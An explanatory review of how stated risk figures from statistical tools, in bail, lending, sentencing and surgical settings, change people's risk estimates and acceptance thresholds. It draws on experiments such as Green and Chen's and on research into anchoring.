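# How a stated risk figure changes what people accept from an algorithm's recommendation

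## What a risk figure can change in a decision

Algorithmic risk assessment uses a statistical formula to estimate how likely a harm is in a particular case, to help the person deciding that case. A judge setting bail may see the estimated chance that a defendant will miss court, a doctor the chance that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years, and a loan officer the chance of default. Most of the formulas are simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the tools that criminal courts use and finds that most rest on classical statistics and that machine learning is rare. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American tool for decisions about release before trial, combines nine factors, apparently with weights rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

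In all these settings a person still makes the decision, and a risk figure can change that decision in two ways. It can change how likely the person thinks the harm is, or it can change how much risk they will accept even though their estimate of the likelihood stays the same. Because both changes can lead to the same decision, researchers find it hard to tell which one a figure has caused.

### Four things people call the score

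The word "score" can refer to a probability, a points total, a category label or a recommendation. With the Padua score, a tool for predicting blood clots in hospital patients, staff add up points for risk factors, and a total of 4 or more puts the patient in the "high risk" category. Guidelines recommend preventive blood thinners only for high-risk patients. The tool doesn't give a probability, but Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, calculated one from the records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals. A clot developed in 1.5% of the 4,541 patients who scored exactly 4. The untreated risk was presumably higher, because about 61% of all the patients received the drugs. A patient with 4 points therefore has a "high risk" label, a recommendation for treatment and a probability of about 1.5%.

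A reader who sees only one of these may guess badly at the others. When the researchers asked 214 physicians what probability of a clot they would call high risk, the median answer was 5%. A doctor who reads the label that way will overestimate the danger about threefold, even though the label isn't false. Patients with the same point score can also have very different estimated risks. In an earlier analysis of different patients, *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a more detailed model to estimate the risk for everyone with exactly 4 points, and the results ranged from 0.35% to 6.3%.

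Turning a probability into a label requires a cut-off, the score at which the label or the recommendation changes, and choosing one means judging which mistakes matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and whether the cut-off should be lower for violent crimes. They treat these as questions of values, which data cannot settle. Technical-looking choices also involve such judgements. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* points out that setting the cut-off to maximize the share of patients correctly classified gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms.

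A recommendation has to take into account the downsides of each option as well as the risk. Readers given only a probability have to weigh those downsides themselves, and some find this hard. In *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients*, a randomized trial, 24% of clinicians found it difficult to translate the risks into practice. Percentages can also correct a misleading label. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' experiences of using and implementing a medical mobile phone app*, about an app that predicts premature birth, mostly thought the danger was lower once they had a percentage instead of a "positive" test result.

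Here, *stated risk* means the estimate of harm shown to the decision-maker, whether as a probability, a points total or a category. *Perceived risk* is the decision-maker's own estimate after seeing it. Stated risks are *calibrated* if they match how often the harm occurs, so that about 10% of the cases marked 10% end in harm. An *override* is a decision against a recommendation.

### The acceptance threshold

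To accept a risk is to choose the option that exposes someone to the harm: releasing the defendant, discharging the patient, approving the loan. Suppose that accepting gains G if no harm follows and loses L if harm does, and that refusing gains and loses nothing. Write p for the perceived risk. Accepting is then worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L,

which is above zero whenever p is below G/(G + L). That fraction is the *acceptance threshold*, the highest perceived risk at which the person still accepts.

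With G = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. At that risk, twenty acceptances produce on average nineteen gains of 1 and one loss of 19, which cancel out.

Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975 with their therapeutic threshold. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes it as the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. The rule is reversed in medicine because treatment is usually the cautious choice. A doctor treats when the probability is above the threshold, and accepts the risk by leaving the patient untreated when it is below. The threshold depends on how harmful each mistake would be. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where they want near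 certainty before starting chemotherapy. Few doctors or judges do this calculation, but the formula is useful because it separates p from the threshold, which a record of decisions alone does not.

A person with the 5% threshold who fears that the risk in some case is 8% will refuse. If a tool then displays 3% and the person believes it, they will accept, even though their threshold is still 5%.

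A second person starts with the same perceived risk and the same L, but does not believe the 3% figure, so their perceived risk stays at 8%. But anyone who follows the tool can point to it if things go wrong, so a bad outcome now brings less blame, and L falls from 19 to 9. The threshold rises to 1/10, or 10%, and the second person accepts as well. In the records, both people switch from refusing to accepting after a reading of 3%. Only the second person's change is *loosening*, a rise in the acceptance threshold so that the person accepts risks they once refused.

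Whether the first person decided well depends on whether the tool's 3% is about right. If it is, the figure corrected an exaggerated fear. The second case is more troubling because the loss L fell only for the decision-maker, while anyone who is harmed loses as much as before. If 8% was the better estimate, someone now bears a risk that the decision-maker previously thought not worth taking.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, formally model this second route. Their baseline threshold is the same fraction, the loss from a needless refusal divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from a harmful acceptance. They then add a penalty for any mistake made against the recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime suffers more if the tool had advised against release. The penalty might come from an audit,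 a public backlash, or the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains, measured relative to the recommended action.

The penalty for going against the tool can raise or lower the threshold. Suppose G = 1 and L = 19, as before. If the tool recommends refusal and a harmful override adds a loss of 20, the threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%, so the person accepts less risk. If the tool recommends acceptance and a needless refusal adds a loss of 1.1, the threshold rises to about 10%, even though the person's beliefs haven't changed. These examples show what blame could do in theory, but McLaughlin and Spiess also cite evidence from bail decisions that recommendations change how judges weigh risk.

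### Anchoring and normalization

Anchoring, which belongs to the first route, happens when a shown number moves a person's own estimate further than the evidence behind the number justifies. Suppose the person who feared a risk of 8% sees the tool's figure of 3%. Given the tool's track record, they should revise their estimate to 6%, but they revise it to 4%. The first two percentage points of that change are learning, and the last two are anchoring. The anchoring matters here because it moves the estimate below the 5% line. Anchoring is hard to prove because a researcher has to know how much weight the figure deserved.

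*Normalization* is gradual loosening, in which a stated risk once treated as a warning comes to seem ordinary. A loan officer who refused applicants marked 6% in January, and approves them in December while still believing the figure, has normalized the risk. Learning from experience can lead to the same change in decisions. If the officer has meanwhile approved a hundred such loans without a default, there is good reason to think the risk is lower than 6%, because a true risk of 6% would produce no defaults only about twice in a thousand tries (treating the loans as independent). The officer might then approve the next loan with no change in threshold. Normalization and learning can be distinguished only by measuring both beliefs and decisions over time.

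### How studies tell the cases apart

Comparing decisions made with and without a figure shows whether the figure had an effect, but not how. Green and Chen (2021) make this point in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* about an experiment in which 83 law students passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment led the students to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. They may have given risk more weight, or they may only have revised their estimates of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges in real courts also weigh retribution and deterrence, so nobody can infer a judge's prediction from the sentence.

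The most direct remedy is to ask for the estimate as well as the decision. Researchers can then draw an *acceptance curve*, the share of cases that people accept at each level of perceived risk, and see whether it moves when the figure appears, as Green and Chen did with two groups of participants. If people accept more cases at the same perceived risk, the threshold has risen. A set of influenza cases on paper shows what a stable threshold looks like. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians gave their estimates and their decisions before and after learning a patient's test result. The probability at which they would treat was 62.8% before and 59.4% after, with overlapping margins of error. New information left the threshold roughly where it was. (The information was a test result and not a risk score, so the study says little about blame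 or recommendations.)

Asking physicians for their own risk estimates has drawbacks, because they estimate probabilities inaccurately and dislike putting numbers on them, according to the literature reviewed in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010). Courts and hospitals also seldom record anyone's private estimate, so field studies need designs that don't depend on one.

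One method, *regression discontinuity*, compares cases just either side of a cut-off. If a label changes from "moderate" to "high" at 10 points, defendants with 9 and 10 points should pose nearly the same risk. A sharp drop in releases between them is then due to the label, or to whatever recommendation comes with it, provided that staff cannot adjust scores to move people across the cut-off. The comparison holds only near the cut-off. It also only partly shows how the label affects decisions, since a judge may take "high" to mean a much greater danger than one extra point warrants.

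*Difference-in-differences* compares changes in a group affected by a new rule with changes in a group the rule doesn't affect. For example, suppose a court introduces a recommendation for minor charges only, and releases rise from 60% to 72% on minor charges and from 40% to 45% on serious charges. The estimated effect is 12 minus 5, or 7 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation. If the risk scores stay the same and only the recommendation is new, a shift is harder to attribute to new information about the defendants.

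Randomizing the score shown to decision-makers is the way to measure its effect that needs the fewest assumptions. Experiments usually randomize whether the decision-maker sees a score, but Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, randomized which score appeared. They built two models of similar accuracy to predict admission to a selective American university, and showed officers one model's score, from 1 to 10, beside each of 19,545 applications. The two models' scores differed for over 70% of applicants. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart. This is evidence against the score having strongly influenced these experts' decisions. However, the score predicted admission rather than harm, the university offered it as a rough signal for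 directing attention, and the experiment tracked admissions, not the officers' own estimates.

### Thresholds inferred from recorded decisions

Where nobody has run an experiment, researchers can use past decisions to infer the risk at which doctors tend to prescribe a treatment. In *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) studied 4,705 Stanford patients whose doctors had considered prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol. They calculated each patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke with a standard formula, fitted a curve relating that risk to the chance of a prescription, and found the risk at which the chance reached 50%. That risk was 23.0% for patients seen before the formula's release in 2013 and 23.7% for those seen afterwards.

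Since a statin is the cautious choice here, a higher figure means that doctors left slightly greater risks untreated. The 0.7-point difference between the two periods is too small to interpret, because fitting a different curve to the earlier patients changes their figure from 23.0% to 20.7%. The stability may only mean that few doctors used the formula, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge.

The risk at which doctors start treatment often differs from the risk they call high. The Cleveland Clinic physicians who called 5% high risk worked in hospitals where half of patients received blood thinners once their predicted risk reached 1.25%. Doctors also differ from one another. Boland and Lehmann gave 56 glaucoma specialists descriptions of 50 invented patients with raised eye pressure, without stating the risks, and asked how likely they would be to recommend treatment. The specialists' average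 threshold was a 23% risk of glaucoma within five years. The most common thresholds were between 10% and 20%, but some doctors would have treated nearly every patient and others almost none.

All these thresholds are based on the risk a formula calculates, without the doctor's own estimate. If a new calculator persuades doctors that their patients are in less danger than they had thought, the doctors will prescribe less at each calculated risk. The inferred threshold will then rise, just as it would if they had become more tolerant of danger.

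## Simulated bail and loan decisions with and without a risk percentage

Green and Chen tried to separate changes in belief from changes in the acceptance threshold. In May 2020 they ran an online experiment with 2,140 American lay people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans.

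### Separating predictions from decisions

In each setting, the researchers randomized whether participants saw a risk percentage beside each case and whether they made predictions or decisions. Predictors estimated the chance of harm in 40 cases, choosing from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Deciders judged 30 cases, choosing to release or detain in the bail setting and to approve or reject in the loan setting. All participants in a setting read short written profiles from the same pool of 300 real cases.

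The percentages came from machine-learning models that the researchers had trained on past cases to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, or whether a loan applicant would default. The models were moderately accurate. Given one defendant who went on to miss court or be arrested and one who did not, the bail model would rate the first as riskier about 67% of the time, and the loan model did about as well with defaults. Participants saw only a percentage, in steps of ten. They had no recommendation to override, so the penalty for overrides that McLaughlin and Spiess describe cannot easily explain the results.

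Green and Chen used the predictors' estimates to stand in for the deciders' beliefs about risk. They did not ask each person for both an estimate and a decision, because a question about risk would have made people think about risk even in the group that saw no percentage, which could have hidden the effect they were looking for. They defined perceived risk for each decision as the average estimate for the same case, taken from predictors who saw the percentage if the decider had seen it and from predictors who did not see it otherwise. Each average included about 18 people's estimates.

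The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which relates perceived risk to the log odds of refusal (detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan):

log odds of refusal = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

"Risk" is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and "shown" is 1 if the participant saw the percentage and 0 if not. The full model also allows for differences between participants, between cases, and between early and late decisions. If the percentage only changes beliefs, c and d should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk will refuse equally often whether or not they saw the percentage. A positive c means more refusals at every level of perceived risk, and a positive d means that refusals rise more steeply as perceived risk increases.

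### Loans: lower estimates without more approvals

Participants overestimated the risk of default. Of the 300 borrowers, 15.3% had defaulted, but predictors who saw no risk percentage put the average risk at 38.5%. Predictors who saw the percentage put it at 24.3%, and their estimates were more accurate. If deciders had lowered their estimates in the same way and changed nothing else, they would have approved more loans. Instead, their rejection rate was 22.1% without the percentage and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

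The regression therefore shows more rejections at the same perceived risk. The fitted values for loans are a = −4.15, b = 0.60, c = 0.74 and d = 0.05, though d is too small to distinguish from zero. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the log odds of rejection without the percentage are −4.15 + 3 × 0.60, or −2.35, which is an 8.7% chance. With the percentage, they are −4.15 + 0.74 + 3 × 0.65, or −1.46, which is an 18.8% chance. Taken at face value, this means people became stricter when shown the percentage, accepting less risk than before.

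To estimate how showing the percentage would affect lending, Green and Chen applied their fitted models to 4,231 other borrowers. Without the percentage, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2%. It fell to 14.9% when the percentage changed only decision-makers' predictions of risk, and rose to 23.2% when it also changed how they responded to risk. On this estimate, greater caution removed 8.3 loans per hundred applicants, slightly more than the 7.3 that better predictions would have added.

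### Bail: a steeper curve

In the bail setting, the percentage hardly changed the average risk estimate, which fell from 40.6% to 38.9%. Detentions fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. The percentage had a larger effect on how strongly detention depended on perceived risk. Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the percentage and by 2.39 with it.

The fitted chances of refusal at the same perceived risk were:

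| Perceived risk | Detained, no percentage | Detained, percentage shown | Loan rejected, no percentage | Loan rejected, percentage shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the bail decisions, when perceived risk was below about 42%, deciders who saw the percentage detained fewer people than those who didn't, and above that point they detained more. Bail decisions below that point were the only ones in the experiment where people who saw the percentage accepted more at the same perceived risk.

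A steeper curve helps groups with lower measured risk more. Among the 47,141 released defendants in the data behind the model, 33.1% of Black defendants and 25.6% of white defendants had missed court or been rearrested. When Green and Chen simulated decisions about 4,375 defendants, the steeper curve lowered detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between their detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

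Participants' answers about how such decisions should be made gave no sign that they had noticed any change in how much risk they would accept. After their last decision, deciders divided 100 points among the considerations that a judge or loan officer should weigh. In the loan setting, they gave the likelihood of repayment 41 points if they had not seen the percentages and 39 if they had, a difference that could be due to chance. In both settings, people who had seen the percentages were less supportive of basing decisions on risk.

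Participants' bail decisions look repeatable. Before the main experiment, the researchers repeated a December 2019 pilot with new participants and the same 100 defendants. The two groups' detention rates for each defendant had a correlation of 0.97. It is less certain whether the changes in refusals reflect changes in the acceptance threshold.

### Whether the threshold moved

The regression uses other people's average estimate in place of each decider's own. This is a problem for the bail result because showing a percentage could steepen the curve just by making people agree with one another.

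Suppose every decider detains any defendant whose risk they estimate at above 50%, and this threshold never changes. For one defendant, the estimates average 40% with a standard deviation of 22 points, roughly the figure that Green and Chen report for their predictors. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 32% of deciders will detain. If showing a risk percentage halves the standard deviation but leaves the average at 40%, only about 18% will detain. For a defendant with an average estimate of 60%, the same change will raise detentions from 68% to 82%. The detention rate therefore rises more steeply with average perceived risk when the percentage is shown, even though no one's threshold has changed.

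Appendix D of the paper considers a related explanation, that the percentage made people more confident in their estimates. The researchers agree that greater confidence would make decisions more extreme at both ends, as in the bail setting. They reply that the loan results show a different pattern and that participants who saw percentages did not report more confidence. They add that even if this explanation were right, risk would still have become a stronger influence on who was detained.

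These replies don't rule out reduced scatter in the bail setting. People can agree more closely without any of them feeling more confident, and a different pattern in loans doesn't show what happened in bail. The reported 22-point figure cannot show whether the scatter shrank either, because it pools predictors who saw the percentage with those who did not. The fitted curves are compatible with reduced scatter, because the perceived risk at which half of deciders detain barely changes, from 45.7% without the percentage to 44.6% with it. The steeper curve affects defendants the same way whatever its cause, but the bail result is weak evidence that anyone's acceptance threshold moved.

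Reduced scatter in participants' risk estimates cannot explain why loan rejections at a given perceived risk doubled. Nearly all applicants had an average perceived risk well below the level at which half of participants would reject them. For such applicants, less scatter should leave fewer participants with an estimate high enough to reject, so rejections at a given perceived risk should have fallen.

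The loan result has a different weakness, because deciders may not have lowered their estimates as far as predictors did. If deciders still thought the average applicant's risk was near 38%, they would have kept rejecting about 22% of applicants, which is close to what happened. One might expect this gap because predictors had to answer on the same scale as the percentage in front of them and could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy, while deciders never had to write down a risk and earned nothing extra for getting it right.

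Green and Chen accept that the percentage might have influenced deciders less than predictors, but argue that this cannot explain the pattern across applicants. Among applicants whose perceived risk fell when the percentage was shown, almost half were rejected more often. To explain this, they say, the percentage would have had to lower predictors' risk estimates for these people while raising deciders' estimates, which they find implausible. But if deciders had ignored the percentage, chance alone would have raised rejection rates for about half of these applicants and lowered them for the rest, and rates actually fell for 52%.

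Deciders did not ignore the percentages entirely, since applicants whose perceived risk fell furthest also tended to do better in the decisions. But a decider could use the percentages to tell safer applicants from riskier ones without concluding that applicants in general were safer than they had seemed. The experiment cannot distinguish that possibility from a lower threshold. Asking deciders for their estimates after the final decision would have helped, because the question could no longer have affected their choices.

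Another explanation in the appendix is that the percentage made loans seem less worthwhile, rather than making defaults more worrying. That would still change the threshold, because a smaller gain from accepting lowers G/(G + L), just as a larger loss does.

These results come from lay people who judged short profiles, and their decisions did not affect the defendants or borrowers. The researchers defend the method by citing studies in which judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases. They do not know why the results differed between the two settings. One of their guesses is that people already think about risk when they consider bail, so the percentage only strengthened that habit, whereas in government lending it introduced a new worry.

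### Law students, judges and probation officers

Experiments with legally trained participants have mostly used labels instead of percentages. The 83 law students mentioned earlier read about two men convicted of stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery, a married executive and a 21-year-old who was unemployed and recently evicted. About half of the students also saw a risk label for each man, "low risk" for the executive and "moderate-to-high risk" for the younger man. The younger man received the longer sentence from 23 of the 40 students who saw the labels, compared with 13 of the 43 who didn't. On average, students who saw the labels gave him about 0.8 years more and the executive about 0.9 years less.

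The labels added little information, because every student had already read the details they were based on, such as age and unemployment. But a student who did not know how strongly those details predict reoffending could still have learned something from the labels.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave 340 judges a written case about a drug offence. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and half of the judges also received risk assessment information, which was the same for both defendants. According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, the probability of incarceration for the poor defendant was 45.8% without the assessment and 61.2% with it. For the affluent defendant, it was 59.5% without the assessment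 and 44.4% with it.

The average probability of incarceration across the two defendants was about 53% in both conditions. The assessment had moved each defendant's probability by about 15 points, but in opposite directions, so a comparison of overall incarceration rates would have shown no effect.

The researchers suggest that judges who saw no assessment treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, and that seeing one led other judges to treat it as a sign of future crime. They also suggest that judges may have read the same score as a higher risk when the defendant was poor. As with the law students, we can't tell from the sentences alone whether the effect came from what judges thought relevant to sentencing or from how much risk they perceived. The judges' case was also borderline and could lead to either probation or incarceration. The researchers expect smaller effects in real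 courtrooms, where judges know more about the defendant.

For *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) surveyed 309 people who worked in juvenile courts, 79% of them as probation officers and 15% as judges or magistrates. Each read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault, and labeled low, moderate, high or very high risk. On average, participants estimated his chance of committing another crime within a year at 17% if the label was "low", 37% if it was "moderate" and 51% if it was "high". Individual estimates varied widely, from 0% to 50% for the "low" label.

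A label therefore leaves much more room for interpretation than a percentage does. Participants also seem to have adjusted the labels to the case. In the study by McPhee and colleagues, the average estimate for an unspecified young person with a "very high" label was 73%, but for the boy in the story with the same label it was just over 50%.

The labels had no detectable overall effect on whether participants would send the boy to a residential facility after he tested positive for marijuana. Participants who gave higher estimates were somewhat more inclined to send him there, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers randomized the labels and not the estimates. An officer who generally takes a dark view of young offenders might both give higher estimates and punish more harshly. The case also left little room for an effect, since participants put the chance that they would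 revoke the boy's probation at only about 10%. Every participant saw a label, so the study did not test the effect of showing one at all.

*What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020) tested whether a risk rating changed the recommendations of 139 judges. The judges read about a theft by a teenager whose history contained either many risk factors or few. Some also read that a well-supported tool had rated him high or low risk, in line with that history. For the high-risk teenager, 56.0% of judges who saw the rating recommended a restrictive placement, such as custody or a group home, against 48.8% of those who did not. These two groups had only 28 and 45 judges at the start of the analysis, so a difference of that size is weak evidence that the rating changed their recommendations.

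The rating had a clearer association with the treatment programmes judges chose. For the high-risk teenager, 96.0% of judges who saw it recommended an intensive programme, against 78.6% of the others. The test of whether the rating's effect depended on the teenager's risk narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Judges who saw the rating also agreed more about programmes for him, as the scatter explanation of the bail curve would predict, although nearly unanimous answers leave little room for disagreement. The rating did not make judges think worse of the teenager or doubt more that he could change, so Jonnson and Viljoen found no sign that it added to stigma.

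### Numbers that should carry no weight

In all these experiments the stated risk was, or was presented as, evidence about the case. Researchers can show anchoring more cleanly with a number that deserves no weight. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments by Englich and colleagues in which participants, including professional judges, chose prison terms after hearing a number. Their sentences moved towards terms suggested by a journalist or a computer-science student, and towards a prosecutor's demand even when participants knew it had been chosen at random.

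The review pooled 29 studies in which 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students, set prison terms or sums of money. Seeing a number shifted the average decision towards it by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with seeing none. Average decisions made after seeing a high number and after seeing a low one differed by 0.91 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results appeared to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this reduced the effects to 0.40 and 0.62.

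Irrelevant numbers shifted decisions nearly as much as relevant ones. Bystranowski and colleagues counted a number as irrelevant if it had no bearing on the case, such as an award on a television court show or the cost of renovating a courtroom. Compared with giving no number, irrelevant numbers shifted decisions by 0.52 standard deviations, and numbers that the law or the evidence made relevant shifted them by 0.59. Legal professionals' decisions shifted by 0.49 and lay people's by 0.64, a difference that could be due to chance.

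Later work supports the general anchoring effect, with some limits. *Combined anchoring* (2021), a preregistered experiment (one planned in advance) with 475 German law students, reports that the sentences recommended by the prosecution and the defence both had an influence, whichever came first, apparently because each influenced different students. A lawyer's recommendation may, however, contain real information about a case. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results from many fields, finds a large average effect that remains after correction for missing studies. The effect is weaker or absent for incidental numbers, which people happen to see before making a judgement. A risk percentage beside a defendant's profile is hardly incidental, since participants know that it concerns the case.

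In the legal experiments, a suggested sentence of three years can directly influence the sentence a judge chooses, because both are measured in years. A bail decision with a risk score involves an extra step. A 30% risk of rearrest can anchor the judge's estimate of the risk, but that estimate then has to affect the choice between release and detention.

Psychologists also disagree about whether an anchor changes what people believe. On one account, people who consider a number recall facts that fit it, and these facts shape their opinion. On another, known as scale distortion, their opinion stays the same and the number only changes how they express that opinion as a figure. Bystranowski and colleagues find support for both. They cite an experiment in which a larger demand from the plaintiff led to larger damages without making the injury seem more severe.

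Scale distortion would also explain Green and Chen's loan results without any change in the acceptance threshold. Predictors who saw mostly low percentages might have written down lower numbers even though they were just as worried about the applicants. Deciders would have been just as worried but had no scale to fill in, so they would have rejected about as many applicants as they did without the percentages.

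## Surgeons shown a calculator's estimate of complications

Surgeons who see a risk calculator's figures can lower their estimates of risk without changing their decisions, much as the lay people in the loan experiment did. *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (Sacks et al., 2016) reports this result from a randomized trial with a national sample of 779 surgeons. Each surgeon read four detailed cases in which the best treatment was uncertain: mesenteric ischemia (a loss of blood supply to the intestine), bleeding in the digestive tract, a blocked small bowel and appendicitis. For 395 of the surgeons, each case came with data from a risk calculator, including the chance that an operation would lead to serious complications or death. The other 384 had only the written case. Both groups estimated the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating,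 then rated how likely they were to recommend surgery on a five-point scale.

The estimates of operative risk were as follows, with standard deviations in the last two columns:

| Case | Calculator's figure | Mean estimate without it | Mean estimate with it | Share of gap closed | Spread without it | Spread with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenteric ischemia | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% | 53% | 23.2 | 20.2 |
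| Digestive bleeding | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% | 37% | 24.1 | 17.4 |
| Blocked small bowel | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% | 111% | 14.9 | 10.6 |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% | 57% | 21.8 | 15.2 |

For mesenteric ischemia, the average estimate from surgeons without the calculator was 39.6 points above the calculator's figure. Among surgeons who saw the figure, the gap was 18.7 points, or 53% smaller. For the blocked bowel, the gap was only 3.5 points without the calculator, and the average estimate from surgeons who had it was slightly below the calculator's figure.

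Many surgeons must have moved their estimates part of the way toward the calculator's figure. If half had adopted the figure and the rest had ignored it, the average would also have moved halfway, but the standard deviation of the estimates for mesenteric ischemia would have risen above 25 points. Instead it fell to 20.2. Whether the surgeons were learning or anchoring depends on how much they should have trusted the calculator, which can't be checked against outcomes because the patients were invented.

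Estimates varied less in all four cases, with standard deviations 13% to 30% smaller. A similar reduction in variation could explain the steeper bail curve in Green and Chen's experiment without any change in people's thresholds.

The surgeons' recommendations hardly differed. Averaged over the four cases, the likelihood of recommending surgery was 3.7 out of 5 in both groups.

### Why the recommendations stayed the same

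One possible explanation is that surgeons who saw the calculator's figure lowered their estimates of both the risk of operating and the risk of not operating, although the figure covered only the operation. The lower estimate of surgical risk would make them more willing to operate, but the lower estimate of the risk of not operating would offset that.

The formula for the acceptance threshold, G/(G + L), shows how this would work. It assumes that refusing does no harm, but a patient who doesn't have the operation remains exposed to the disease. Escaping that danger is most of what the patient gains from surgery, so if waiting comes to seem safer, G shrinks, and so does the highest operative risk worth accepting. Suppose a surgeon puts the risk of operating at 65% and the risk of waiting at 80%, then lowers them to 44% and 59% after seeing the calculator's figure. Surgery still looks safer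 by 15 points, so the advice stays the same. A researcher who had asked only about the operation would have seen the estimated risk fall without a change in advice, and concluded that the surgeon had become more cautious.

A companion study allows a rough estimate of how large the second shift would have to be. Sacks, Dawes and colleagues (2016), in *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate*, asked 767 surgeons about the same four conditions. Surgeons whose estimate of operative risk was one standard deviation above average were 29.6 percentage points less likely to operate than those one standard deviation below it, a difference of about 15 points per standard deviation. The calculator had lowered estimates of operative risk by about half a standard deviation on average, so, other things equal, about 7 more surgeons in a hundred should have recommended surgery. Surgeons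 were also more likely to operate when they thought not operating was riskier. This association was similarly strong, so a fall of slightly under half a standard deviation in the perceived risk of not operating would cancel the increase.

The trial would have had trouble detecting an effect of that size. If 7 in 100 surgeons had moved up one step on the five-point scale, the average would have risen by only 0.07. The result is therefore better evidence against a large change in recommendations than against a small one.

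The *affect heuristic* might lead surgeons to revise a risk that the calculator didn't cover. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues gave this name to the habit of judging risks and benefits from an overall feeling. For example, someone who learns only that a technology is very useful may also think it safer. A surgeon who reads a reassuring figure might feel better about the patient's prospects overall, and so judge both surgery and waiting to be less dangerous.

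The trial cannot show that feelings had any such effect, because surgeons reported only their estimates. A surgeon could also lower both estimates by reasoning that a patient with a 25% risk of complications is presumably healthier than one with a 65% risk, and so has better chances without surgery too. Or seeing a low number could lead surgeons to give a lower next answer on the same percentage scale. The affect heuristic also doesn't clearly predict the result. If the good feeling had been about the operation itself, surgeons should have seen more benefit in operating and recommended it more often.

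Surgeons might also decide whether to operate before estimating the risk. In the companion study, differences in perceived risks and benefits accounted for 39% of the variation in decisions, but this is a correlation, and a surgeon who already wants to operate may give a lower risk estimate to fit that preference. A calculator could then correct the estimate without changing the decision.

A simpler obstacle, seen in a more recent trial, is that clinicians' thresholds differ widely. *Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception* (2026) asked 72 clinicians whether to keep using scans to monitor patients with a type of pancreatic cyst that can become cancerous. A calculator had no detectable effect on their decisions or risk estimates, though a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate one. The clinicians also gave the cancer risk at which they would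 change their recommendation. The typical answer was 8% or 9%, but in one case the middle half of the answers ran from 3% to 20%. With thresholds this varied, lowering everyone's estimate by a few percentage points would change only a few clinicians' recommendations.

### Urologists who saw the risks of both options

If surgeons offset a lower operative risk with a guess about the risk of waiting, giving them both figures might help. An experiment with 333 urologists in 2022 came close to testing this. *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* describes six cancer cases in which surgery was debatable. The researchers randomly assigned the urologists to see the case alone, with numerical risks, or with a visual display that a panel of urologists had helped design. Hung-Jui Tan, who presented the study, said in a UroToday interview, *The Effect of Visual and Numeric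 Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior* (2023), that urologists had asked to see life expectancy, cancer outcomes, complications and what would happen without treatment together.

The share of urologists who favoured surgery ranged from 19.2% for one prostate cancer case to 68.8% for a case of invasive bladder cancer, and it did not differ significantly between the three groups in any of the six cases. But *Visual and numeric risk information reduces variation in surgeon risk perception* (2023) reports that estimates of the chance of dying from something other than the cancer varied less among urologists who saw the figures in either format. The pattern was similar for the other risks.

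Tan takes the unchanged recommendations as confirming that surgeons decide largely by intuition. That may be right, but narrower estimates need not change the total number of recommendations for surgery, even among surgeons who follow their estimates closely. In three of the six cases, 51% or 52% of the urologists favoured surgery. If the calculator's figures lowered the high estimates as much as they raised the low ones, about as many urologists would have moved towards surgery as away from it. Sacks's trial is harder to explain this way, because the average estimates also fell in that trial.

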